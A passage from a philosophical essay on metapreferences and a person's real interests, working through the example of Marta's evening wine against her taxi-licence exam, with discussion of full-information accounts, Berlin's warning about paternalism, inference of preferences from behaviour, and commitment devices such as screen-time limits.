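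The same reasoning applies to Marta's evenings, using the figures from the comparison with Jeffrey's theory. If she prefers wine, drinking it is worth 10 and abstaining is worth 4. If she preferred no wine, abstaining would be worth 12. Her second-order preference therefore favours taking a pill that removes the craving, but it gives her no direct reason to abstain while she still craves wine.

For Marta, however, abstaining may be a way to lose the craving. Suppose that thirty evenings without wine would end it. She would lose 6 on each of those evenings, or 180 in total, and gain 2 on each of the remaining 335 evenings of the year, or 670 in total. If a failed attempt just returned her to her old evenings, it would be worth trying as long as her chance of success was more than about 27 per cent. So on Bruckner's view, Marta can have a strong reason to abstain tonight, although Kara has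 no reason to spend merely because she wishes she were a spender.

Suppose Marta starts a treatment tomorrow that will certainly remove her craving, whether or not she drinks tonight. On Bruckner's view, her second-order preference then gives her no reason to refuse a last glass. This seems right if she only wants to be rid of the craving. But she may have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, in this case a wish that the craving not move her to act. If she drinks because of the craving, that wish fails tonight, whatever happens tomorrow. Abstaining would fulfil the wish even if it changed none of her desires.

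*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) models such attitudes formally. It treats liking a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. Marta would prefer "preferring study to wine" if she would rather willingly give up wine for study than give up study for wine. So what she could have chosen matters as well as what she gets, because she gives up wine by studying only if there is wine to drink. The model shows that people can consistently care about how they choose, but not that caring about this gives them a reason to act.

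The American philosopher Gary Watson would doubt that it does. He objected to Frankfurt that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, he thinks second-order desires are irrelevant and that what matters is whether people can bring their desires into line with what they value. He takes valuing something to mean judging it good. This is broader than a value in Bayón's sense, since Marta can judge the licence good for her without thinking that everyone should want one.

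*Free Agency* (Watson 1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing this, not even something that other considerations outweigh. Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. The first has decided that a celibate life would be the most fulfilling, but still thinks he is giving up something of value. The second believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and doesn't think he is giving up anything of value. Both men have the desire, but only the first regards it as a reason to act.

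Watson admits that any desire can give someone a reason if leaving it unsatisfied causes suffering. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower might do that as well as satisfying it would. If Marta saw her craving only as an irritation, the pill would be as good as the wine. Most people who enjoy wine want more than relief from a craving. Watson points out that we value some activities, such as eating for pleasure, only because we have appetites for them. So Marta can think that a glass of wine has some value on evenings when it appeals to her, and still judge that studying has more.

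A defender of the metapreference account could respond by adopting Watson's distinction. Marta's preference for her wish to study would then have authority because it expresses her judgement that studying is more worthwhile. Bruckner's view allows this, since he separates reflective judgements from mere second-order preferences. In earlier work he also discussed preferences that people adapt to their circumstances, as when the fox decides he doesn't want grapes he can't reach. He argued that such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection.

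But if this defence gives authority to judgement, a desire gains none from being higher-order, because judgement can side with either desire. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel described someone who wants a Porsche and wants to be rid of that desire, but who might judge that he should get rid of the second-order desire because it is spoiling his fun. Marta's judgement can also be wrong. Scanlon and Parfit would say that her reason to study comes from whatever makes studying worthwhile, and that her judgement is only an attempt to recognise that reason.

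The defender can still claim that Marta's endorsement sometimes gives her a reason she wouldn't otherwise have. If driving and nursing are both worthwhile, for example, her commitment to one can give her a further reason to pursue it. But when she is deciding whether to finish a bottle that will ruin her chances in the exam, her endorsement is better understood as a sign that she has noticed the reasons against finishing it. This claim is weaker than the claim that interests give reasons because they are preferences about preferences, but it doesn't imply that Kara should spend her savings.

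### Other people's reasons

Marta's sister has invited her to dinner and is deciding whether to put wine on the table. She knows that Marta wants to drink less. She may care about how Marta's life goes, and she may also think that how much Marta drinks is up to Marta. The philosopher Stephen Darwall calls the first attitude care, which concerns a person's good, and the second respect, which concerns her authority to make her own decisions and to demand that others let her.

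The two reasons often favour the same act. If Marta asks for water, her sister should bring it for both reasons. But they can conflict, because people are entitled to make some decisions badly. If Marta knows the risks and decides to give up the exam, her sister may have good reason to argue with her, but forging Marta's signature on the entry form would be disrespectful.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that a person's own good is a reason to argue with him, persuade him or plead with him, but not to force him. He allowed that someone may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. For the same reason, a bystander could knock the glass of petrol from the hand of Williams's drinker, who wants gin. Marta's wine is different, because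 she knows what is in her glass. Mill thought that when harm is possible but not certain, others should warn an adult and leave the decision to him.

One of Mill's arguments for deferring to people is that they usually know their own circumstances and feelings better than anyone else does. Deference is then a way of serving their good, so the argument is weaker when an outsider knows better. If Marta's sister could reliably predict which evenings Marta would regret, the argument would give the sister less reason to hold back. Darwall's idea of respect would still apply, because Marta keeps her authority over her own evenings even if she is bad at predicting which ones she'll regret.

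Respect and care also require different things of Marta. Her sister can act on concern without any request, for instance by buying a good alcohol-free wine because she has noticed how Marta feels after drinking. But a preference isn't a request, so if Marta privately wishes that someone would stop her from drinking, she hasn't authorised anyone to do so until she asks.

Suppose she does ask. Before dinner she tells her sister, "Don't give me any wine tonight, even if I beg." At ten o'clock she begs. Both statements are Marta's, so her sister can't simply defer to her. Knowing why she changed her mind would help. If she has just heard that the exam is cancelled, her earlier request has probably lost its point. If she only has a craving, this is the situation she had in mind when she made the request, and her sister has a good reason to keep the bottle in the cupboard. Refusing to pour is also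 a mild measure, since Marta has no right to her sister's wine. Locking the door to stop her from going to a bar would be far more serious, and an informal request before dinner surely doesn't authorise it.

Unless Marta has asked them to, other people shouldn't treat her metapreference as what she really wants and her craving as something that gets in her way. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises a similar habit among economists, who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. It argues that they implicitly picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and give that agent authority over the person's interests. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether economists can avoid paternalism when people's preferences are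 inconsistent. In a simpler case, if Marta orders a glass of wine, the waiter should bring it even if he once overheard her say that she wished she didn't like it, because the authority to order is hers and doesn't depend on which of her preferences he thinks is wiser.

How high an aim ranks in Marta's own preferences also doesn't determine how much it matters to others or how much they owe her. Scanlon pointed out in 1975 that someone may be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim to other people's help with the monument is weaker than his claim to help in getting enough to eat. Similarly, even if the grass-counter wants his wish to count grass to prevail over everything else, including eating, his neighbours have more reason to bring him food than to help him count.

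Friends and relatives may have further reasons because they care about the person and her projects. Marta's sister has a reason that a stranger lacks to test her on street names, and she would still have it even if Marta would be just as well off in another job. For Worsnip, what someone cares about can give her reasons, whether it is her own life or another person's. The sister's reason to help with the exam can come from her own aims as well as from Marta's good, and she may give up an evening she would rather have spent at the cinema. But her aims give her no authority over Marta's, so if Marta wants to revise alone tonight, her sister should let her.

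## Testing whether a believed interest is a real one

Marta's sister can leave her alone to revise and still doubt that Marta needs a taxi licence. Marta believes that passing the exam and drinking less are in her interest, but people are sometimes wrong about their interests. Her real interest, if there is such a thing, is what she would believe to be in her interest after correcting every error in that belief. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling a believed interest from a real one. The tests differ mainly in how much Marta would have to change before anyone should trust her judgement of her own interests.

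### Bayón's three marks of a bad plan

Miguel Márquez reports that Bayón, on page 127 of his book, names three defects that make a plan of life prudentially irrational: the agent suffers from some incapacity, the plan rests on false or insufficient beliefs, or its final aims are incompatible with each other. Only incompatible final aims are specific to prudence, since an incapacity or a false belief can also spoil a single act, such as mixing petrol with tonic.

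Marta can use these defects as a checklist. She shouldn't make her plan while drunk, or while so depressed that nothing seems worth doing. Her drinking is harder to classify. If she depends on alcohol, she may be unable to carry out a plan that she was able to make. That would be a reason to add treatment to the plan, but her wish to drink less would be just as sensible.

Her mistaken beliefs matter only if correcting them would change her plan. If she thinks the exam has sixty questions when it has fifty, her plan can stay the same. But she might give it up if she learned that new drivers in her city work mostly at night, or that her eyesight is too weak for the licence.

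Wine and the licence compete for her evenings, but her final aims are compatible because she can study on twenty evenings and drink on ten. They would be incompatible if she wanted to drive every night and also spend every night with her sister. The checklist would then show that she has to give something up, but not what. She might be wise to keep both aims until she has tried the job.

Miguel Márquez uses Bayón's list of defects as a test, counting a plan as prudentially rational if it has none of them. She doesn't demand complete knowledge, since most people, as Bayón concedes, rely on rules of thumb. She thinks imprudence is easier to recognise in practice, as in crimes of negligence, and that we can demand more prudence from doctors, judges and politicians than from other people.

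This makes the checklist usable, but passing it is weak evidence that an interest is real. Rawls's grass-counter passes if he is healthy, knows the facts about lawns and wants nothing else. It's also unclear when beliefs are "insufficient". Marta has never driven a taxi for a living, so in one sense she can't know enough about it. The stronger tests specify how much she would have to know.

### Four stronger tests

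Most of these tests belong to a family called full-information accounts. Norlin (1995) explains that, on these accounts, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the ways her life might go. Loeb (1995) rejects these accounts but thinks they have survived many counterexamples partly because they fit two strong intuitions: something that could never attract Marta hardly seems good for her, and she seems better placed to judge her life the more she knows about it.

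The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed an influential version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, what he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person confronts her desires with the relevant information by repeatedly bringing it to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts. Marta's desire for wine could therefore be rational in Brandt's sense even if the wine contained a harmful additive that nobody had discovered.

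Peter Railton, another American philosopher, proposes a test that requires full information. Suppose that a person, A, gained complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and stopped making mistakes in reasoning. Call this improved person A+. In a passage that Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms* quotes, Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ now wants for himself. The answer determines what is good for A.

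Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest. As Atheist Ethicist (2016) retells the case, the milk would upset his stomach and make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him even though he doesn't want them. According to Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton thinks such interests can also explain how people's desires develop. If Lonnie happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may choose it next time and gradually come to want it without learning why it helps.

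The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a similar idea in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009; first published in 1989), where he defines values as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. His definition concerns what "we" value, so to test Marta's interest we would have to apply it to her alone and consider only what she wants for herself. She would imagine a driver's working week in as much detail as she could and ask whether she would want to want it.

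William Connolly, an American political theorist, proposed a test based on experience instead of imagination. In *The Terms of Political Discourse* (1974), he held that one policy is more in a person's real interest than another if she would choose its result for herself after experiencing the results of both. Marta would live through a year of drinking as she does now and a year of drinking less, and then choose between them.

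These tests can disagree. Heathwood quotes the philosopher James Griffin's example of a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he educated his palate. If his good is whatever he would want when fully informed, then serving him caviar tonight is good for him, even though he will hate it. Railton's test avoids this result, because an adviser who loves caviar can see that his untrained self would not enjoy it. Connolly's test also avoids it, as long as the man tastes the caviar with the palate he has now.

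Railton and Lewis both define a person's good by desires about desires, which makes their tests a natural way to improve the metapreference account. Marta's interest would then depend on how she would want her desires to be if she knew more, rather than on how she wants them to be now. But an adviser can approve of a desire because having it is useful, not because its object is good for her. Suppose Marta will pass the exam only if she aims to come first. A well-informed adviser would then want her to want to come first, even if coming first would do her no more good than coming tenth. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues more generally that what we could reasonably want ourselves to desire if we were fully informed doesn't match what we intuitively count as part of our well-being.

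### Could one person take in every life?

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these tests as a bird's-eye point of view from which a person would survey all her possible lives and also see each one as she would if she were living it. Rosati argues that nobody could occupy this position, because what a life is like depends partly on the character of the person who leads it. To know what it is like to be a nurse who finds hospitals fascinating and a driver who finds them dull, Marta would have to share both reactions. She can't do that at once, and if she took on each character in turn, it's unclear whether the person who finally compared the two lives would still be Marta.

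David Sobel made a related argument in 1994. If an adviser learns about Marta's possible lives from descriptions, the descriptions may fail to convey experiences the adviser has never had. If the adviser lives each life in turn, memories of the earlier lives will distort the later ones. Someone who remembers living in ten cities can't find out what it is like to spend a whole life in one village and never wonder about anywhere else. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but suddenly recovering the memories of people with very different values might leave the adviser too bewildered to judge well.

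Connolly's test seems easier to pass, since Marta has only two results to compare, but the order of the two years may matter. She may choose sobriety if the sober year comes last, because she has lost her craving, or wine if the drinking year comes last, because she has stopped caring about the exam. We could count a choice as showing her real interest only if she would make it in either order. The test would then sometimes give no answer, but that seems better than an answer that depends on which year came last.

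A defender of full information can also point out that most decisions don't require knowing what every possible life is like. Marta has had hangovers and clear mornings, and she can compare them without knowing what it's like to be a nun. Rosati's objection is much stronger when the choice would change a person's values, as when a struggling artist considers becoming a banker. Then there may be no fact about what the person would choose if fully informed, because no one could be fully informed in the required sense.

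### The same facts in words and pictures

Even an adviser who knew every relevant fact would have to represent them in some way. In a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good", Velleman argued that the same information can affect a person's desires differently depending on how she represents it. Marta could learn what heavy drinking does to the liver from a percentage, a diagram or a photograph of a diseased organ. The photograph might put her off wine permanently, while the percentage leaves her unmoved. Brandt requires ideal vividness, but a film of Marta laughing with her friends over a bottle could be as vivid and accurate as the photograph.

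Vivid information can also change what a person wants in ways unrelated to their good. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that if he kept vividly in mind what goes on inside people as they digest their food, he might not want to dine in company. That would not show that he is better off eating alone.

Railton has a better answer to Gibbard's case than Brandt does. An adviser who has lost his appetite from thinking too much about digestion can recognise the cause, and he needn't want his actual self to lose his appetite too. But he then has to decide which effects of information to pass on and which to ignore. We could ask him to rely only on desires that survive every fair way of presenting the facts. Someone would still have to decide which ways are fair, including whether it is fair to show a photograph of a liver.

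### Why listen to the adviser?

An adviser may know everything about a person and still not care about him. Heathwood observes that an ideal adviser might find his actual self's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and wish him ill. Richard Arneson considered stipulating that the adviser's sole aim is to advance the person's well-being. Heathwood points out that this seems viciously circular, because it defines what is good for a person as whatever someone who wants what is good for him would want him to get.

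Railton's wording suggests a way to avoid the circle. He asks what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Someone who is about to wake up dehydrated in Lonnie's hotel room has a strong motive to want Lonnie to drink water. This gives the adviser a stake in the outcome without mentioning well-being. It works for most people, though perhaps not for someone who hates himself and would welcome the suffering.

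Zhuang raises a different objection with the example of David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Listening to music would be good in itself for him, so his ideal self would presumably want him to go. Zhuang asks how anyone could know this. If only the ideal David knows, Zhuang thinks the explanation may be circular, because it ends in personal desires that the theory hasn't explained. If we infer it from David's present love of music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If David would become a music lover only with full information, it's unclear why this should matter to the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears the music.

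The charge of circularity is weak, because David's good could depend on a fact about his psychology that no observer has discovered. Zhuang is right that advice based on tastes David doesn't have can seem irrelevant to him, but Railton's adviser is supposed to take into account that David lacks them. The adviser has no obvious reason to want David to go to the festival if he would be bored and learn nothing from it. But if he would be bored for ten minutes and then enjoy himself for three hours, the advice is good even though nothing in his present desires supports it.

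Rosati has a deeper version of this worry, that the judgements of our fully informed selves lack authority over us. As Beaulieu explains in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati holds that full-information accounts identify a person with her current set of motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Marta, for example, may have an ideal of herself as independent and sober that conflicts with most of what now motivates her. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are themselves among a person's motives. If so, an adviser who starts from all of Marta's motives must start from her ideals as well as her cravings. The best reason for a full-information theorist to take metapreferences seriously is that they help to make the adviser recognisably Marta's.

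### Who chooses the ideal conditions?

Theories of idealised preference usually appeal to what a person would prefer after rational reflection, with full information, no pressure and enough time. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that these requirements are themselves metapreferences. People may think their emotional moments best show what they really prefer, and the article cites evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Marta might think she understands herself better when she is laughing with friends than when she is alone at the kitchen table with a list of pros and cons. A theorist who counts only what she would prefer at the table assumes, contrary to her own view, that calm reflection is the better guide to her preferences.

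The same could apply to Bayón's requirement that final aims be compatible. Franklin and colleagues observe that people often resolve conflicts inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and how the issue is framed, but also seem to want consistent ethical views. They treat this wish as a third-order preference. Someone who didn't share it might ask why an inconsistent plan is a defect, although she would soon find she couldn't carry it out.

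If Marta's own metapreferences determine the conditions, the test keeps more of her authority, because nobody else decides which version of her to believe. But her metapreferences may themselves depend on the conditions under which she forms them. Suppose that her sister asks her, once when she is calm and once when she is excited, which state is better for judging her life. There are four possible pairs of answers:

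| When calm, Marta trusts | When excited, Marta trusts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | Calm reflection is the test |
| Excitement | Excitement | Excitement is the test |
| Calm | Excitement | Each state supports itself |
| Excitement | Calm | Neither state supports itself |

When Marta's answers agree across moods, she has a real preference about how to judge her life, and others have good reason to use it. When she uses a different test in each mood and endorses each one while using it, her metapreferences can't choose between the two. When she endorses neither test while using it, she has no stable view. Agreement doesn't prove that she is right, since someone with a thoroughly distorted view of herself might give the same answer in every mood.

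Franklin and colleagues are convincing about calm, emotion and how long to reflect, on which reasonable people differ, but less convincing about information. The man who mistakes petrol for gin needs no preference about his preferences to make the truth relevant, because he wants gin and the glass doesn't contain any. Some people do prefer not to know certain facts. Marta may want to wait until after her exam for the results of a liver test, because worrying would keep her from studying. But this is a preference about what to live with for the next month, and the state of her liver still matters to what is in her interest.

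So the proposal is circular if we use it to prove to a sceptic that Marta's metapreferences deserve authority. It is more defensible as a way of finding out what Marta would stand by, provided that false beliefs about the means to her ends count as errors whether or not she minds having them. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak metapreference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. If Marta only mildly favours calm reflection but badly wants to travel the world, doubts she has on a calm evening shouldn't be enough to cancel the trip. This restriction seems sensible, but it leaves open how strong a metapreference must be to override a first-order preference.

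### Sour grapes

A person can pass most of these tests because she has stopped wanting what she can't have. Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Suppose Marta fails the taxi driver's exam three times and then says the job is dull. If she gets everything she still wants, a desire theory seems to imply that she is doing well. Heathwood notes that such a situation may still strike us as unfortunate.

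Elster distinguished sour grapes, in which a person's desires adjust to what is possible without her noticing, from character planning, in which she sees that something is out of reach and deliberately sets out to change what she wants. If Marta had looked at her results, decided that she would never pass and trained herself to take an interest in nursing, that would have been character planning. According to Franklin and colleagues, the philosopher Ben Colburn makes a similar objection to hidden influences, that a person who is unaware of them can't correctly understand why she has the preferences they produce.

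In his 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, Bruckner gives less weight to their origin. He asks whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection, even if she never actually reflects on it. This test works well in many ordinary cases. A man of fifty who no longer wants to play professional football has adapted to his age, and he'd be worse off if he hadn't. Rosati (2006), in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good*, points out that everyone has to choose among and rank their preferences, because money and time are limited and some pursuits become impossible with age. Parents also shape their children's preferences long before the children can assess them, so a preference can't be suspect merely because circumstances produced it.

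Reflection is less reassuring when a person's standards have adapted along with her desires. A woman who grew up being told that girls can't drive may not want a licence, and on reflection she may approve of not wanting one because she thinks driving is improper for her. Learning how the preference arose might change her mind. If Marta learned that she had begun to call taxis dull on the day of her third failure, she might apply again. But the woman may accept the explanation and still approve of her preference, because she thinks her upbringing taught her the truth.

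Bruckner's best reply is to separate the rationality of the woman's preference from the quality of her options. Given that she can't get a licence, it may be rational for her not to want one, and she may be happier for it. But she might still be better off with the option of driving, and her contentment doesn't by itself excuse those who withhold it. This reply is a persuasive defence of her rationality but an incomplete test of her real interest, because we also want to know what she would prefer if she could get a licence. The conditions that Miguel Márquez places on autonomy, such as adequate options and freedom from manipulation, help explain why her endorsement counts for less than the retired footballer's. Connolly's test would also require her to experience life with a licence before choosing to do without one.

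### Berlin's warning

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that talk of a person's real wishes could be dangerous. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", he described how people divide the self into a "real", rational part and a lower part of passions and unruly desires. They may then identify the real self with something larger than the person, such as a state, class or church. A government that claims to know what the real self wants can ignore what people say and force them to obey in the name of their own freedom. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

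Every test in this section depends on what Marta would choose if she were different. An official could lock her in a clinic on the grounds that a fully informed Marta would want to stay sober, and tell her that she is only getting what she really wants.

Berlin supplied much of the reply himself by distinguishing two claims. One is that someone may be coerced for a good he is too blind to see. The other is that he isn't being coerced at all, because his real self has agreed. The official can be right about Marta's interest and still be wrong to say that she has agreed to anything. A surgeon who knows that a patient would consent to an operation if she understood it still has to explain it and ask her. So a defender of real interests can treat the tests as evidence about what is good for Marta and still hold that her actual consent determines what others may do to her.

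This answers the logical point but not the political one. Rulers who want to coerce people will find claims about real interests useful whether or not philosophers approve, especially when no one can check what a fully informed person would choose. A sensible safeguard is to distrust any claim about Marta's real interest if nothing she could say or do would count against it. If she tries a sober year, understands the consequences and still prefers her old life, an official who insists that her real self disagrees is no longer testing the claim against evidence.

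If we gave up the idea of real interests, an employer could point to his workers' low expectations as proof that they need no better pay, and a company that sells wine could point to Marta's purchases in the same way. To criticise either of them, we have to be able to say that people can be wrong about what is good for them. Marta's sister can say so without taking over Marta's decisions. If she suspects that Marta would hate the job, she can ask a driver to let Marta ride along for a few night shifts. Marta would learn something she can't get from her books, and could still take the exam.

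## Inferring interests from what people choose and say

Marta's sister has to go by what Marta does and says to find out which of her own desires Marta would like to prevail. Economists usually trust choices more than words, while interviewers have to rely on words. Inferring an interest from either requires assumptions about the mistakes people make.

### What a choice leaves out

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases, so that economists wouldn't have to make claims about feelings they couldn't observe. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, states the axiom behind the proposal, which is that someone who could have had x or y and chose only x doesn't prefer y to x.

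Sen objects that people choose for more than one kind of reason. Someone may give to charity because seeing poverty upsets her, or because she thinks she has a duty to people who are worse off. The donation looks the same either way. An economist could define "preference" to include either motive, as in the "definitional egoism" that Sen criticised, but this wouldn't tell us what benefits her.

A choice also depends on the available options. In one of Sen's examples, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes an apple if there are two. She likes apples equally in both cases. Similarly, if Marta has only wine and tap water in the house, pouring the wine doesn't show that she prefers it to alcohol-free wine.

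The American philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2000 that nobody can infer preferences from choices alone, because choices also depend on beliefs. With suitable beliefs, any choice is compatible with any preference. For example, an investor may buy a share because she wants a high return and expects the share to rise. If we didn't know what she expected, we could also explain the purchase by supposing that she wants to lose money and expects the share to fall.

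Hausman accepts that choices reveal preferences once we know the chooser's beliefs. Berneman disagrees in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*. Suppose an investor wants the higher return and believes that a soybean fund will provide it, but buys a different fund by mistake or in a moment of emotion. An observer who knew her beliefs would wrongly conclude that she prefers low returns. If someone insists that the purchase shows what she really believed, Berneman replies that we could then establish her beliefs only after seeing her choice, so we couldn't use them to work out her preferences.

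Even without these difficulties, Marta's choice would show only that she prefers an evening with wine to one without. She might have that preference whether she was content with her taste for wine or longed to lose it.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

It may seem that watching Marta for longer would solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it wouldn't. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They call this complete description of her behaviour her policy, π, and explain it by two things the observer can't see. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. The planner, p, turns those values into actions, and includes all her biases and errors. Together they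 produce her behaviour:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the agent's policy π and wants to find its reward function R. But every possible R fits, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't work out either number.

Here are three readings of Marta's nightly wine:

| Reading | What Marta wants | How she pursues it |
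|---|---|---|
| Contented | Wine | Effectively |
| Tempted | To drink less | Badly, because she gives in each evening |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | By habit, whatever her goals |

Once its details are filled in, each reading could fit every glass Marta will ever pour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. A physicist can use either theory, because it makes no practical difference which is right. But it makes a difference to Marta's sister, who should bring a good bottle if Marta is contented and leave it at home if she is tempted.

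We can also reverse any interpretation of Marta's choices by giving her the opposite goals and a planner that works against them. Instead of being a contented drinker, she could hate wine and always do what she hates.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits Marta's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent reading describes what she does and adds only that she wants nothing, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. Reversing a reading barely lengthens it, so simplicity can't rule out the reversed readings either.

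A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to say how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that we couldn't tell from Marta's behaviour which of her acts are mistakes, since judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and even within one person. Because nobody has formally defined "sensible", they only conjecture that sensible explanations are never among the simplest. But they can show without this conjecture that simplicity fails to select the right explanation, since an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple.

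An observer must therefore add assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable way of pursuing it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, call these normative assumptions. They give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Most people would hardly notice that they were assuming this. Other normative assumptions are metapreferences, such as the view that moral values should take priority over tastes when a person's preferences conflict.

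The theorem undermines everyday judgement less than it may seem to. Marta's sister never seriously considered that Marta might hate wine and always do what she hates. People often agree about each other's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. But assumptions that rule out absurd readings of someone's drinking may not settle which plausible reading is right, since many people drink contentedly and many others give in to temptation.

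A wrong assumption about people's errors can also mislead an observer. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that these errors are random. In the usual version, if Marta values an evening with wine more than one without by an amount d, the odds that she drinks are e^d to 1, where e is about 2.718. Suppose she drinks on twenty-five evenings out of thirty. The odds are 5 to 1, so d is about 1.6, and the observer concludes that she clearly prefers wine. Watching her for another year would make him more confident. But if she keeps making the same error, the errors don't cancel out, and she may prefer not to drink.

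### Paying to prevent one's own choice

Economists have a simple model of an error that recurs every evening. A person with present bias gives full weight to what happens now and reduces the weight of everything later by the same fraction. If the fraction is one half, she values an option as follows:

value = what happens now + ½ × everything that happens later

Suppose that a glass of wine gives Marta 3 on the evening she drinks it and costs her 5 the next day. Her brother enjoys wine just as much, but it costs him only 2.5. Here is how each of them sees the same glass on the evening itself and a day ahead:

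| | On the evening | A day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | 3 against 2.5, so she drinks | 1.5 against 2.5, so she would rather not |
| Her brother | 3 against 1.25, so he drinks | 1.5 against 1.25, so he still wants to |

An observer couldn't tell Marta and her brother apart by counting bottles. But if a shop offered them a cupboard that locks until morning, Marta would pay up to 1 for it a day ahead, because she expects to drink and sees this as a net loss of 1. Her brother would pay nothing, because the lock would leave him 0.25 worse off. Economists call such a lock a commitment device. Marta's willingness to pay for it is evidence of a metapreference, since she is trying to stop herself from acting on one of her own wishes.

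A person who refuses the lock may still have a metapreference. If Marta doesn't foresee her weakness, she will assume she will still think tomorrow evening that the glass isn't worth it. She will then see no need for a lock and, like her brother, won't buy one.

Buying the lock doesn't prove that she has a metapreference either. She may want to please the person offering it, keep the wine from her guests or avoid a quarrel with her sister. She may also have ticked the wrong box. We can check for carelessness by also offering her the opposite contract, which would penalise her for drinking too little. If she would sign both, signing either one is weak evidence of a metapreference.

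Even a sincere purchase requires only that Marta ranks tomorrow's options differently today than she will tomorrow evening. One of Frankfurt's wantons, who has no view about which of his desires should move him, could lock up the wine to get what he wants now, just as he might lock it away from a thief. To distinguish him from Marta, we would have to ask what each of them thinks of the desire to drink. If Marta would mind giving in to it even on an evening when the wine did no harm, her attitude isn't based only on expecting a headache.

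### Limits on screen time

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied commitment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. The participants installed a smartphone app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily limits. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases participants couldn't immediately override it, so they had to decide before they were tempted.

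Nobody paid this group to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted them and kept those limits in place into the last weeks of the experiment. Over twelve weeks, the group used the six kinds of app for 22 minutes a day less than the control group did, a reduction of 16 per cent. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

The researchers also offered some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. They were still using the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests the apps are habit-forming. When participants compared this bonus with a fixed payment, 24 per cent said they valued the bonus more because they wanted to give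 themselves an incentive to cut down. Like the limits, this suggests they wanted to influence their own later choices.

Carrera and colleagues showed that people may accept commitments carelessly or to please the experimenters. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept screen-time limits for weeks, instead of accepting an unfamiliar contract once. They also found even larger self-control problems when they estimated them from how much people valued the bonus, and people who used the limits more tended to report more signs of addiction. This is a good answer to the worry about carelessness, because random choices wouldn't produce such a pattern. It is less convincing about the wish to please, because the surveys guided participants to set limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal, and the researchers expect the effect would have been smaller without this guidance.

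Some participants also resembled the Marta who doesn't foresee her weakness. The control group repeatedly underestimated their future use of the apps, by about 6 minutes a day on average, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

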